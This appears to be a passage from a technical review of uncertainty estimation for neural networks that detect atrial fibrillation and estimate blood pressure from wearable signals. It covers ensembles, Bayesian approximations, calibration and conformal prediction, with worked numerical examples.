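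Suppose all five networks predict blood pressure 6 mmHg too low, and the true noise has a standard deviation of 8 mmHg. The variance that minimises the loss is 64 + 36 = 100, which gives a standard deviation of 10 mmHg. The interval could still be wide enough on similar windows. But because the networks agree, all of the ensemble's uncertainty would be classed as noise, and a doctor might repeat the recording when a better network was needed.

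An ensemble also misses some uncertainty when all its members are trained on the same data. Jiménez and colleagues point out that the members' disagreement then reflects only the randomness of training, not how the predictions would change with a different training set. They measured both effects by generating 20 artificial datasets and training ten networks on each. The predictions varied more across these 200 networks than across the ten members of an ordinary ensemble. Ensembles trained on resampled data also showed too little variation, since resampling can't supply cases that the original data lack.

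Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, offer a partial defence of ordinary ensembles, which vary only the random seed. They randomly reweighted the training examples many times to imitate drawing new datasets, trained several networks on each version, and divided the disagreement into a part due to the data and a part due to the seeds. The seeds contributed more in all four of their tasks. The data part was 11% as large as the seed part on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs, and 66% as large on 900 images of skin lesions. By these figures, an ordinary ensemble captures about 90% of the combined disagreement on CIFAR-10 but only about 60% on the skin images. The small dataset may not be the only reason for the difference, because for the skin images they trained just a small network on top of an existing one.

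The skin images are probably the better guide to medical signals, which often come from few people. The DeepBeat training set that Bench and colleagues used has 106,249 windows from only 88 people, 38 of whom supplied the windows without AF. Training five networks on all the windows doesn't measure how the predictions would change if the researchers had recruited a different 88 people. Resampling whole people instead of windows would address this more directly, but each network would train on only about 56 different people and would probably be less accurate. Reweighting people, in the style of Jain and Bates, would keep everyone in the training set.

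How much an ensemble's members differ also depends on the architecture. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied networks for data whose items are linked, such as road sensors. Members trained from independent starts gave nearly identical predictions, even on shifted data where the errors grew. The paper describes this as sharply different from other kinds of deep learning, and the convolutional networks of Moulaeifard and colleagues disagreed more on recordings from outside sources. Still, anyone who uses an ensemble has to check that its members differ.

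Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating the disagreement as a lower bound on the uncertainty that better data or a better model could remove. Large disagreement is then good evidence that the training data leave a prediction unsettled, but small disagreement doesn't show that the prediction is right. They advise using held-out data or expert knowledge to check separately for errors the networks share. For a new patient group, that means comparing the ensemble's predictions with cuff readings or ECGs from some of those patients.

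## Bayesian approximations: averaging over plausible network weights

Bayesian inference represents uncertainty about a model as a probability distribution over its weights. It averages the predictions from every possible setting of the weights in proportion to each setting's probability, whereas an ensemble counts each network's prediction equally.

### Bayes' rule for weights

Let θ stand for all the weights of a network and D for the training data. The prior, p(θ), describes which settings seem plausible before training. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability that a network with those weights gives to the training labels. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of each setting given the data:

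p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / ∫ p(D | θ′) p(θ′) dθ′

The predictive distribution for a new window *x* is the average over all settings, weighted by the posterior:

p(*y* | *x*, D) = ∫ p(*y* | *x*, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

If only three settings were possible, the calculation would be easy:

| Setting | Prior | Relative likelihood | Posterior | Predicted probability of AF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 3 | 60% | 90% |
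| B | 40% | 1 | 20% | 60% |
| C | 20% | 2 | 20% | 20% |

The posterior is the prior times the likelihood, rescaled to add up to 100%. Averaging over the posterior gives a 70% probability of AF. MAP training would use only setting A, the most probable one, and output 90%.

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, describe ordinary training as a crude Bayesian approximation that puts all the probability on one setting of the weights. This does little harm if the posterior has a single sharp peak. But many settings of a large network's weights usually fit the data, and Wilson and Izmailov argue that averaging over them should improve both accuracy and calibration.

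The integral in Bayes' rule is impractical to compute because it runs over every possible setting of the weights. Trying ten values for each weight means testing 100 combinations for two weights and 10 to the power of 180,000 for a small network with 180,000 weights, each on the whole training set. Practical methods therefore choose a simpler distribution, usually called *q*, draw some settings from it and average their predictions. For blood pressure, they combine the means and variances as an ensemble does.

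Even an exact posterior could be too confident about new patients. The usual likelihood multiplies the probabilities of all the labels, as if every window were independent evidence, so the posterior narrows as windows accumulate. The DeepBeat training set has about 1,200 windows per person. In the extreme case where each person's windows were identical, the standard deviations of the weights would be roughly 35 times too small.

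### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a technique for reducing overfitting. At each training step, it sets a random share of the network's units to zero, so that no unit can depend too heavily on particular others. Dropout is normally off during prediction. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed leaving it on and running each input through the network many times. Setting a unit to zero has the same effect as setting its outgoing weights to zero, so each pass uses a different draw of the weights. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their variance measures how much they differ across draws.

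Gal and Ghahramani also justified the method mathematically. They showed that training a network with dropout before every layer of weights and the usual penalty on large weights minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of dropout networks and the Bayesian posterior of a deep Gaussian process. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and a deep Gaussian process is a model that defines probabilities over whole functions. The method is practical because a network already trained with dropout can supply uncertainty estimates without retraining.

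As in an ensemble, the variance between passes does not include the noise in the true values. The original formula adds a constant noise variance, but a network can also predict a separate variance for each window. Bench, Desai and colleagues did this for AF and blood pressure in *Uncertainty quantification with approximate variational learning for wearable photoplethysmography prediction tasks* (2025).

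Dropout needs only one training run but many passes for each prediction. Bench and colleagues used 100 passes for each AF window, twenty times as many as a five-network ensemble needs.

### Learning a mean and a spread for every weight

Variational inference trains *q* directly. In the mean-field version, each weight has its own Gaussian, independent of all the others, so the program learns a mean and a standard deviation for each weight. At every training step, it draws a random value for each weight, runs a batch of windows through the network and adjusts the means and standard deviations to reduce this loss:

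loss = −E_q[log p(D | θ)] + KL(*q* ‖ prior)

The first term is the average misfit of networks drawn from *q*, and the second is the distance of *q* from the prior. The negative of this loss is called the evidence lower bound because it can never exceed the logarithm of the evidence, which is the integral in Bayes' rule. The gap between the bound and the log evidence is exactly the KL divergence from *q* to the true posterior, so reducing the loss brings *q* closer to the posterior without the need to compute the evidence.

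The prior term can outweigh the data term in the loss. With a standard Gaussian prior, a weight that keeps a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 adds nothing to the loss. Narrowing the standard deviation to 0.1 adds about 1.8 per weight, or about 181,000 for a network with 100,000 weights. With 100,000 AF windows, going from coin-flip guesses to perfect predictions lowers the misfit by only about 69,000. Training may then leave most weights near the prior, where they mainly add noise.

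Treating the weights as independent can also understate their uncertainty, because weights can compensate for one another. If only the sum of two weights affects the predictions, one can be larger whenever the other is smaller. Suppose each has a posterior standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is −0.99. The best independent approximation gives each a standard deviation of 0.14, about a seventh of the true value.

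A recent variational method, Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON), also learns a Gaussian over the weights, but its updates resemble those of Adam, a standard training algorithm. It estimates how sharply the loss curves along each weight and assigns a smaller variance to weights with higher curvature. The researcher chooses the starting estimate of the curvature, and a low value makes the initial distribution wide.

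### Exploring the surroundings of a trained network

Other methods start from an already trained network. In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods for scoring sleep in mice and rats.

The Laplace approximation measures how steeply the loss rises around the trained weights. A steep rise means the data and the prior determine a weight precisely. For a single weight, the variance is one divided by the curvature, so a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1 and a curvature of 4 gives 0.5. For a whole network, the curvature is a matrix with a row and column for every weight, so a network with 180,000 weights has a matrix of over 32 billion entries.

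Last-layer Laplace avoids this by holding the weights in all earlier layers fixed. A final layer that turns 100 features into two scores has 200 weights (ignoring constants), so its curvature matrix has only 40,000 entries. But the method can't represent uncertainty about the features. If the earlier layers can't distinguish premature beats from AF, no draw of the final-layer weights can either. In the sleep-scoring tests, last-layer Laplace reproduced the original network's scores.

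SWAG (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian) continues training at a constant learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. Each step uses a random batch of data, so the weights keep moving instead of settling. SWAG records the weights at intervals and fits a Gaussian to them. The Gaussian includes the variance of each weight and the main ways the weights moved together, so it can represent some of the compensation that the mean-field method misses. However, how far the weights move also depends on the learning rate, which the researcher chooses.

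Langevin sampling adds noise on purpose. Each step changes the weights as follows:

new θ = old θ − η × gradient + √(2η) × random noise

Here η is the step size, and the gradient is the slope of the loss, including the prior. The gradient moves the weights towards a good fit, while the noise keeps them from settling there. At a step size of 0.0001, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.014 per weight. If the steps are small and the run is long enough, the weights visit each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability, even if the posterior isn't Gaussian. But successive weight settings are nearly identical, and a run of practical length may never leave the region where it began.

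### One basin or several

The loss of a neural network has many basins, regions of weights with low loss separated by regions with higher loss. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, found that networks trained from different random starts end in different basins and make different predictions. Networks taken from a single training run, or sampled near it, can have quite different weights but make similar predictions. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) also describes ensemble members as reliably ending in different basins.

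Laplace and SWAG average over weights from a single basin of the loss, and mean-field inference usually does too. Dropout is harder to classify. Gal and Ghahramani call its distribution over weights highly multimodal because each group of weights is either present or zero. But all the resulting networks come from one training run, and Bench and colleagues mention the hypothesis that they sample only a small region around a single peak of the posterior.

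Wilson and Izmailov argue that exploring several basins matters more than describing one of them accurately. A second network that makes the same predictions as the first adds almost nothing to the average, however probable its weights are. They tested this on a small artificial problem where 200 long sampling runs gave a nearly exact Bayesian answer. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to that answer than mean-field inference, which was much too confident in the gaps between clusters of data. Adding networks improved the ensemble, but drawing more samples from the mean-field distribution hardly helped.

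From this they conclude that deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had presented as a non-Bayesian alternative, are a form of approximate Bayesian averaging. They also propose MultiSWAG, which fits a SWAG Gaussian in each of several basins. It did better than an ordinary ensemble on heavily blurred photographs and took no longer to train, but it needed more passes for each prediction.

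Not everyone accepts that ensembles are Bayesian. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that they lack the formal justification of traditional variational and sampling methods. Because an ensemble gives each network an equal vote, its average can differ from the Bayesian one. Suppose one basin holds 90% of the posterior probability and predicts 150 mmHg, while another holds 10% and predicts 120. The Bayesian average is 147. If random starts reach each basin half the time, the ensemble's average approaches 135 as more networks are added.

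The same review describes two attempts to close the gap. Pearce and colleagues showed that an ensemble approximates posterior inference if training pulls each network towards its own random draw from the prior. Wild and colleagues later established a more rigorous link between ensembles and variational inference. For ordinary ensembles, the Bayesian interpretation explains well why varied networks help, but it doesn't guarantee that their predictions are weighted correctly.

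### BayesBeat

In *BayesBeat*, an early application to wrist signals, Das, Shanto and colleagues (2020) used mean-field inference to train an AF network with about 180,000 parameters on the DeepBeat recordings. They first had to divide the data again. The original test set was small and contained overlapping windows, and DeepBeat's own network scored an F1 of 0.96 on it but only 0.69 on the validation set. (F1 combines the share of AF windows that a network detects with the share of its AF alarms that are correct.) The new training, validation and test sets contained 132, 20 and 23 people, respectively.

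For each window, the program computed *p*(1 − *p*) for every draw of the weights, where *p* is the probability of AF, and averaged the results. Das and colleagues kept the windows that scored below 0.05 and compared the results with those of a conventional network with 7.5 million parameters:

| Network | Windows kept | AF windows found | Non-AF windows correctly cleared | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
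| Conventional | 100% | 66.4% | 81.9% | 0.684 |
| BayesBeat | 100% | 72.2% | 72.0% | 0.671 |
| BayesBeat, low scores only | 54% | 72.8% | 89.2% | 0.754 |

Filtering reduced false alarms substantially but hardly changed the share of AF windows found. It is unclear how much the Bayesian weights contributed to this. For a single draw, a score below 0.05 means a predicted probability under about 5% or over 95%. Averaging the score over draws measures aleatoric uncertainty and leaves out the disagreement between draws. A conventional network could filter on its softmax probability in almost the same way, but Das and colleagues tested the conventional network only on the unfiltered windows, where it did slightly better than BayesBeat.

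They also tested both networks on 125,629 windows from 35 intensive-care patients in another dataset. BayesBeat scored 0.822 and the conventional network scored 0.686. This comparison is fairer because both networks were scored on every window. But the conventional network was about 40 times larger and had a different design, so the Bayesian training may not explain the difference.

### When the researcher sets the spread

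In 2025, Bench and colleagues examined how much the results depend on settings the researcher chooses. For AF, they trained the same small convolutional network with three dropout rates and with three starting curvatures for IVON. The training, validation and test sets had no people in common, and the test set contained 24 people. They averaged 100 draws for each prediction.

| Method and setting | Ranking score | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Gap between error rate and half the entropy |
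|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 5% | 0.84 | 0.064 | 0.053 |
| Dropout, 10% | 0.85 | 0.055 | 0.067 |
| Dropout, 40% | 0.85 | 0.036 | 0.096 |
| IVON, 0.001 (widest start) | 0.80 | 0.026 | 0.106 |
| IVON, 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.073 | 0.040 |
| IVON, 0.5 (narrowest start) | 0.78 | 0.074 | 0.044 |

The ranking score is the chance that a random AF window receives a higher AF probability than a random window without AF, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Dropout ranked windows better than IVON at every setting. More randomness in the weights brought confidence closer to accuracy but made entropy a worse guide to the error rate. The choice of setting therefore depends on whether the doctor will see confidence or entropy.

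These averages don't show that, with dropout, predictions with very low uncertainty tended to be "not AF". A clinic that relied only on the most confident outputs would therefore miss many AF cases.

For blood pressure, Bench and colleagues used a larger network, 50 passes and a shared-patient split. The average systolic error was 9.5 mmHg at a dropout rate of 1%, 8.6 at 5% and 11.2 at 40%. They didn't train this network with IVON, partly because of the computation required. Their AF networks had used 60 weight draws for each training batch.

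In both tasks, a higher dropout rate increased the share of uncertainty that the method classed as epistemic, even though all the networks for a given task learned from the same data. A final layer that adds up 100 contributions of 1 mmHg each, some positive and some negative, illustrates how the rate affects the spread of predictions. Dropout removes each contribution with probability *r* and enlarges the rest to keep the average unchanged. The sum then has a standard deviation of 10 × √(*r*/(1 − *r*)), which is 2.3 mmHg at a rate of 5% and 8.2 mmHg at 40%. A real network's weights adapt to the rate during training, but the formula doesn't include the number of patients, so more data can change the spread only by changing the weights.

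Defenders of dropout reply that the rate needn't be arbitrary. Bench and colleagues recommend trying several rates and keeping the one with the best calibration on a validation set, and a variant called Concrete Dropout learns the rate during training. Tuning can make the spread about right for patients like those in the validation set. But the spread still doesn't measure ignorance, and it isn't guaranteed to grow by the right amount for an unfamiliar patient.

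### Priors without a medical meaning

Researchers usually choose a Gaussian prior centered on zero for the network's weights because it is convenient. A doctor may have a well-founded prior belief about how common AF is among 70-year-olds, but nobody has such a belief about an individual weight. In their 2026 comparison, Bench and colleagues warn that poorly defined priors can make Bayesian uncertainty estimates unreliable.

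Wilson and Izmailov reply that a prior on the weights matters only through the prior over functions that it produces together with the network's design. A convolutional network with random weights already treats similar inputs similarly. In their tests, untrained networks gave more strongly correlated outputs to two images of the same handwritten digit than to images of different digits. They also cite an experiment in which passing photographs through an untrained convolutional network raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 54% to 71%. The width of the prior mattered little as long as it wasn't too narrow.

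This is a good answer for images, but it is less clear that random filters encode anything useful about pulse waves, because the important pattern in AF is the timing of beats several seconds apart. A conventional prior can also cause trouble in practice. In BayesBeat, Das and colleagues used a standard Gaussian, and the network underfitted when they gave the prior term the weight recommended in earlier work. Removing the term led to severe overfitting. They finally multiplied the term by 0.00001, which, in their loss formula, is equivalent to counting every training window 100,000 times.

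The resulting distribution is no longer the posterior for the stated prior and data. Wilson and Izmailov regard this rescaling, called tempering, as a reasonable way to improve calibration. If so, the justification for the final uncertainty estimates comes largely from their performance on held-out patients and much less from Bayes' rule.

### A closer approximation can be less robust

Sørensen and colleagues cite 2021 work by Izmailov and colleagues showing that a more accurate posterior doesn't necessarily make a network more robust when the inputs change. Bringing *q* closer to the true posterior may therefore not always improve uncertainty estimates.

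This can happen with electrical hum, for example. Suppose the training recordings contain no hum, and one weight in the network affects the output only when hum is present. The data then provide no information about that weight, so its posterior is the same as its prior. MAP training sets the weight to zero because only the penalty on large weights affects it, so hum from a new device doesn't change the network's output through this weight. Networks drawn from the exact posterior have random values for the weight, so hum changes their outputs in random ways. The resulting spread in their predictions is a useful warning, but their average prediction can be worse than the single network's.

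Wilson and Izmailov want averaging to produce an accurate predictive distribution, which doesn't require matching the posterior everywhere. A few networks that differ in relevant ways may achieve this better than a detailed description of a single basin. The sleep-scoring results fit this view, since methods that combined several basins did best overall on recordings from other laboratories and strains. But if closeness to the posterior doesn't ensure robustness, a hospital can't rely on it to judge a method and has to test the method on recordings from its own patients and devices.

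## Correcting the estimates on held-out data, and conformal prediction

Researchers can use held-out recordings to correct uncertainty estimates as well as to test them. Suppose a network's 90% intervals contain only 80% of the true blood pressures of patients who supplied no training data. Widening the intervals until they contain 90% corrects this, even if no one knows why they were too narrow. The network's own estimate is the starting point, and its errors on the held-out recordings, called the calibration set, determine the final uncertainty. Moulaeifard and colleagues set aside 16,200 windows from 45 people to calibrate blood pressure estimates.

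### Rescaling with a single number

For classification, temperature scaling divides every class score by the same number, the temperature *T*, before the softmax. At a temperature of 2, the earlier scores of 2 for AF and 0 for "not AF" become 1 and 0, and the probability of AF falls from 88% to 73%. With the network's weights fixed, a program searches for the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the calibration set. This temperature is above 1 if the network is overconfident.

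Because the order of the classes stays the same, the network makes the same diagnoses as before. With two classes, the windows also keep the same ranking by probability of AF, and a probability of 50% stays at 50% whatever the temperature. Being unable to move this point is a limitation if AF is rarer among new patients than in the training data, because the AF probabilities may then all be too high. Logistic calibration can correct this by adding a constant to the rescaled score. But neither method is flexible enough for every network, and Harris and colleagues warn that a single number may not be enough when the miscalibration is more complex.

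For regression, variance scaling multiplies every predicted variance by *T*. With the Gaussian loss, the best *T* is the average ratio of squared error to predicted variance over the calibration set. If that average is 1.44, every standard deviation grows by a factor of 1.2, so 10 mmHg becomes 12 mmHg.

Correcting the squared-error ensemble of Moulaeifard and colleagues would mean multiplying its standard deviations by about five to match its errors. The windows on which the networks' predictions are closest would still get the narrowest intervals, whether or not the errors on those windows are smaller.

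### Binning and isotonic regression

Histogram binning groups the calibration windows by predicted probability and replaces each prediction with the observed share of AF in its group. If 62% of the windows with predictions between 70% and 80% show AF, every new prediction in that range becomes 62%.

Isotonic regression also averages within groups, but the data determine where the groups begin and end. It fits the step function with the smallest squared error among all those that never decrease. Wherever a window with AF has a lower prediction than a window without it, the procedure merges neighbouring windows until the averages are in order. With six calibration windows, it might work like this:

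| Network's probability of AF | True label | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | not AF | 0% |
| 30% | not AF | 0% |
| 40% | AF | 50% |
| 60% | not AF | 50% |
| 80% | AF | 100% |
| 90% | AF | 100% |

Six windows are too few to justify probabilities of 0% and 100%, so isotonic regression needs far more data than temperature scaling, which estimates only one number. But it can correct overconfidence in one range of probabilities and underconfidence in another. For blood pressure, it maps predicted variances to observed squared errors in the same way. It can't reverse the network's ordering, so if the noisiest windows have the smallest predicted variances, the best non-decreasing function is flat and gives every window the same variance.

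Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that, with *K* fixed bins and *n* independent calibration cases, binning keeps the expected gap between stated and true probabilities to at most √(*K*/(2*n*)). For 10 bins, that is about 7 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 2 points with 10,000. They also prove that temperature scaling can't have a comparable guarantee for all data distributions. Temperature scaling keeps different predictions distinct, so a prediction such as 81.37% may occur only once in the calibration set, and one label is not enough to check a probability. Binning avoids this by treating similar predictions as identical, which loses some detail.

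### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Variance scaling also relies on the bell shape. Take the earlier example, in which nine errors in ten have a standard deviation of 6 mmHg and the tenth has one of 25. Variance scaling gives these results:

| Stated coverage | Half-width of the Gaussian interval (mmHg) | Actual coverage | Half-width needed (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16 | 94% | 12 |
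| 95% | 19 | 95% | 18 |
| 99% | 25 | 97% | 41 |

Conformal prediction takes the required width directly from the errors, separately for each level of coverage. Vovk, Gammerman and others developed it from the late 1990s, and Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the split version, now the usual one, in 2002. It has four steps:

1. Choose a score that measures how badly a possible answer fits the network's output. For a network with a predicted mean and standard deviation, the score of a pressure can be its distance from the mean, divided by the standard deviation.
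2. Compute the score of the true pressure for each of the *n* calibration windows, and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Find the score at rank ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the error rate the user will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score *q*.
4. For a new window, return every pressure with a score of *q* or less.

With 99 calibration cases and 90% coverage, α is 0.1 and the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90. Suppose the 90th smallest score, *q*, is 1.8. The five-network ensemble described earlier predicted 123 mmHg with a standard deviation of 11.6. Since 1.8 × 11.6 is about 21, the interval runs from about 102 to 144 mmHg. If the errors had followed the predicted Gaussians, *q* would have been about 1.64 and the interval 104 to 142, so the correction widened it slightly.

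The formula uses *n* + 1 instead of *n* because the new window counts as one of the cases. With only eight calibration cases, the rank for 90% coverage would be nine, but there is no ninth score, so the method returns every possible pressure. A finite interval needs at least nine calibration cases for 90% coverage and 99 cases for 99%.

### Why exchangeability is enough

If the new patient's true pressure were known, we could compute its score and add it to the 99 calibration scores, making 100. If the cases are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The interval contains the true pressure exactly when the new score is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score, which is the same as being among the 90 smallest of all 100 scores. The probability of this is 90%.

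This argument doesn't depend on how the network works or how its errors are distributed. Ties can only raise the coverage, and without ties it exceeds the target by at most 1/(*n* + 1). *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) explains intuitively that the calibration scores measure how well the network predicts cases outside its training data, and exchangeability lets us apply that measurement to future cases.

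The same ranks can test a single candidate pressure. A pressure of 150 mmHg for the example window has a score of 27/11.6, or about 2.3. If three of the 99 calibration scores are at least that high, the candidate is among the four most extreme of 100 cases, so its p-value is 4%. The 90% interval excludes it because 4% is below 10%. The conformal interval is the set of all pressures that pass this test.

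Splitting the data means that the people in the calibration set can't be used to train the network. Full conformal prediction avoids the split by adding the new window to the training set with each possible pressure in turn and retraining every time. Trying every whole number from 60 to 220 mmHg would take 161 training runs for one window, so researchers rarely use this version.

### A bad network gets wide intervals

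The VitalDB recordings can show how much width a poor network costs. If their systolic pressures, which average 115 mmHg, followed a Gaussian, three very different sources of predictions would all reach 90% coverage with a large calibration set and the absolute error as the score:

| Source of the prediction | Standard deviation of the errors (mmHg) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A network with moderate skill | 11.6 | prediction ± 19 |
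| The number 115 for every patient | 19 | prediction ± 31 |
| A random draw from the pressures of other patients | 27 | prediction ± 44 |

Coverage therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that a method can achieve coverage trivially by returning every possible answer. The width of the intervals reflects both the quality of the network and the choice of score.

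With the absolute error as the score, every window gets an interval of the same width. Dividing the error by the predicted standard deviation solves this problem if the standard deviation tracks the errors, but it assumes that the width should double when the predicted uncertainty doubles. *Towards Trustworthy Vital Sign Forecasting* (Wang, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) relaxes that assumption for forecasts of heart rate, blood pressure and other vital signs. One of its methods finds held-out cases with uncertainty estimates similar to the new case's and sets the width from their errors alone, so it can follow a more complicated relationship between uncertainty and error. However, the selection of cases depends on the new patient, so the simple rank argument no longer applies.

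Conformalised quantile regression starts from a network that predicts a lower and an upper quantile. The score is how far the true pressure falls outside that range, and is negative if it falls inside. Suppose the predicted 5% and 95% quantiles are 104 and 139 mmHg. A true pressure of 145 has a score of 6, and a true pressure of 120 has a score of −16, because it lies 16 mmHg inside the nearer end. If *q* is 3, the final interval is 101–142. If *q* is −2, the original range was too wide, and the interval shrinks to 106–137.

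In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) generally prefer this method to scaling a standard deviation, because the network learns the relevant quantiles directly. The method can also use quantiles from other sources. Bench and colleagues applied the same score to the outputs of a quantile network and to quantiles computed from a network's predicted Gaussian, which let them compare the two on equal terms.

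Moving both ends of a 90% interval by the same amount can still leave all the misses on one side, which matters in medicine. For example, the true pressure could be above the upper end in 10% of cases. Computing a separate correction for each end, each with an error rate of 5%, limits the misses on either side to 5% on average.

Researchers have to choose the network and the score before they look at the calibration errors. If they train two networks and keep the one with the smaller errors on the calibration set, those errors are smaller partly by luck, and the guarantee no longer holds.

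### Sets of diagnoses

For classification, conformal prediction returns a set of classes. A simple score for a class is one minus the network's probability for it. Suppose an ECG network distinguishes four rhythms, and the 90th smallest of 99 calibration scores is 0.85. The set then includes every rhythm with a probability of at least 15%. If the probabilities for a recording are 62% for AF, 25% for atrial flutter, 8% for premature beats and 5% for a normal rhythm, the set is "AF or flutter". If the probability of AF is 93%, the set is "AF" alone.

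This score produces the smallest sets on average, but they tend to cover hard cases too rarely and easy ones too often. Adaptive prediction sets use a different score, which adds up the probabilities from the most likely class down to the true one. If the true rhythm in the first recording is flutter, the score is 62% + 25% = 87%. For a new recording, the method adds classes in the same order until their total probability reaches the threshold from the calibration set. With a threshold of 90%, the set for the first recording would contain AF, flutter and premature beats.

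Prediction sets are awkward when the only answers are "AF" and "not AF". A set with both answers is always correct but gives no information, though it can signal a need to repeat the test. A set can also be empty, in which case it is always wrong. If a network is right 95% of the time, naming its preferred class gives 95% coverage, so the simple score has to return empty sets for some windows to bring coverage down to 90%. Users can avoid this by setting a higher coverage target, but Bench and colleagues judged such sets too difficult to interpret and chose a different conformal method for AF.

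### Venn–ABERS: an interval for the probability

The Venn–ABERS method, which Vovk and Petej introduced in 2014, returns a range for the probability of AF. It runs isotonic regression on the calibration set twice, once with the new window added as "not AF" and once with it added as "AF". The two corrected probabilities for the new window are the ends of the range.

The network gives a new window a 70% probability of AF, and we calculate the range for this window using the six calibration windows in the table above. If we label the new window "not AF", it joins the 40% and 60% windows in one group. One of these three windows shows AF, so the lower end is 33%. If we label it "AF", it joins the 80% and 90% windows, which both show AF, so the upper end is 100%. The range is wide because one extra label can change the estimate a lot when there are only six others. With thousands of calibration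 windows, the two ends are usually close together, unless few of those windows have predictions similar to the new one's.

One of the two labels is correct, and with that label the new window enters the isotonic regression just as the calibration windows do. Its corrected probability is then the share of AF windows in its group. Under exchangeability, the new window is equally likely to be any member of the group, so that share is the right probability. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the end of the range computed with the true label is perfectly calibrated, but nobody knows in advance which end that is. The result also applies to all windows with the same corrected probability taken together, so an individual patient's own probability of AF may lie outside the range.

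### What 90% coverage promises

The probability in the conformal guarantee applies to the whole procedure of drawing a calibration set, computing *q*, drawing a new case and checking whether its interval contains the true value. Over many repetitions, the interval contains the true value at least 90% of the time. The guarantee doesn't imply that the patient with the interval from 102 to 144 mmHg has a 90% chance of a pressure in that range.

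A method can have 90% coverage even if none of its individual sets has a 90% chance of containing the true value. As an extreme example, a program could ignore the signal and return every possible pressure nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time. Its coverage would be exactly 90%, but that figure would be useless to a doctor who had seen the set, because the full set always contains the patient's pressure and the empty set never does.

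A hospital also has just one calibration set, and the coverage it gets depends on that set. If the cases are independent and the scores have no ties, the coverage over all future patients follows a known beta distribution. With 99 cases and a 90% target, its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so a hospital could easily end up with 87% or 93%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using around 1,000 cases, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%.

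Here too, the number of people matters more than the number of windows. If the 16,200 calibration windows of Moulaeifard and colleagues were independent, the standard deviation of the coverage would be about 0.2 percentage points. In the extreme case where all the windows from one person had the same score, there would be only 45 separate scores, and the standard deviation would be around 4 points. (New patients raise further problems for the guarantee, which later sections take up.)

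### No free guarantee for one patient

A doctor would prefer conditional coverage, which means 90% coverage among patients with the same signal as the patient being treated. Marginal coverage is a much weaker guarantee. In the example with errors of 6 and 25 mmHg, an interval of ±12 mmHg covers 90% of all windows, but about 96% of the quiet ones and only 37% of the noisy ones.

Conditional coverage is possible for a few groups chosen in advance, if each has enough calibration cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no useful method can guarantee it for individual signals without assumptions about the data. In Angelopoulos and colleagues' version of the result, a method that guarantees 90% conditional coverage for every possible data distribution must return an infinitely long interval at least 90% of the time. This applies whenever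 the inputs vary continuously, as pulse waves effectively do, even when the actual data are simple and well behaved.

The reason is that exact signals practically never repeat. Suppose one precise waveform always came with a pressure of 190 mmHg but made up only one window in a billion. The calibration set would almost certainly look the same whether or not that waveform existed, so to guarantee coverage for it, the method would have to include 190 in its interval without any evidence. The same argument applies to every waveform and every pressure, so the method can't exclude any pressure.

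In practice, nearly everyone assumes that similar signals go with similar pressures. If they do, a good score can make coverage much more even across different kinds of windows. But this improvement depends on both the network and the assumption, and the conformal guarantee doesn't cover it.

### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian can object that a doctor needs a probability that expresses what is reasonable to believe about this patient given everything known, not a long-run error rate. Suppose a 90% conformal interval for a patient's current blood pressure is 102 to 144 mmHg, but a cuff reading ten minutes ago showed 170 and the patient has had no treatment since. Someone who knows this would not bet nine to one that the pressure is in the interval. The interval may still be valid, because the procedure is right 90% of the time across patients. Bench and colleagues also warn that methods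 based on long-run frequencies may give inaccurate estimates when data are scarce, as they often are in medicine.

Defenders of conformal prediction can reply that the network can take the cuff reading as an input, and that the score can come from a Bayesian model. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a version that uses the Bayesian predictive distribution. The score is high where the predicted density is low, so the method returns the pressures with the highest density, and the calibration set determines the cut-off. If the distribution has one peak near 120 mmHg and another near 150, the result can be two separate ranges. These sets achieve the required coverage even if the Bayesian model is wrong, though they may then be larger than necessary. If the model is correct, and under some technical conditions, they are on average the smallest sets that achieve that coverage.

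Angelopoulos and Bates also argue that Bayesian networks need many assumptions to achieve coverage on their own, and that these are often wrong or impossible to check. The impossibility result partly supports this, since a probability for a single patient has to rest on some assumption. Bayesians are right that doctors want such a probability, and a well-founded prior would be a good reason to trust it. But neural networks rarely have one, because their priors describe weights instead of patients. Without one, it seems more sensible to use the Bayesian estimate to decide which windows get wider intervals, and held-out errors to decide how wide.

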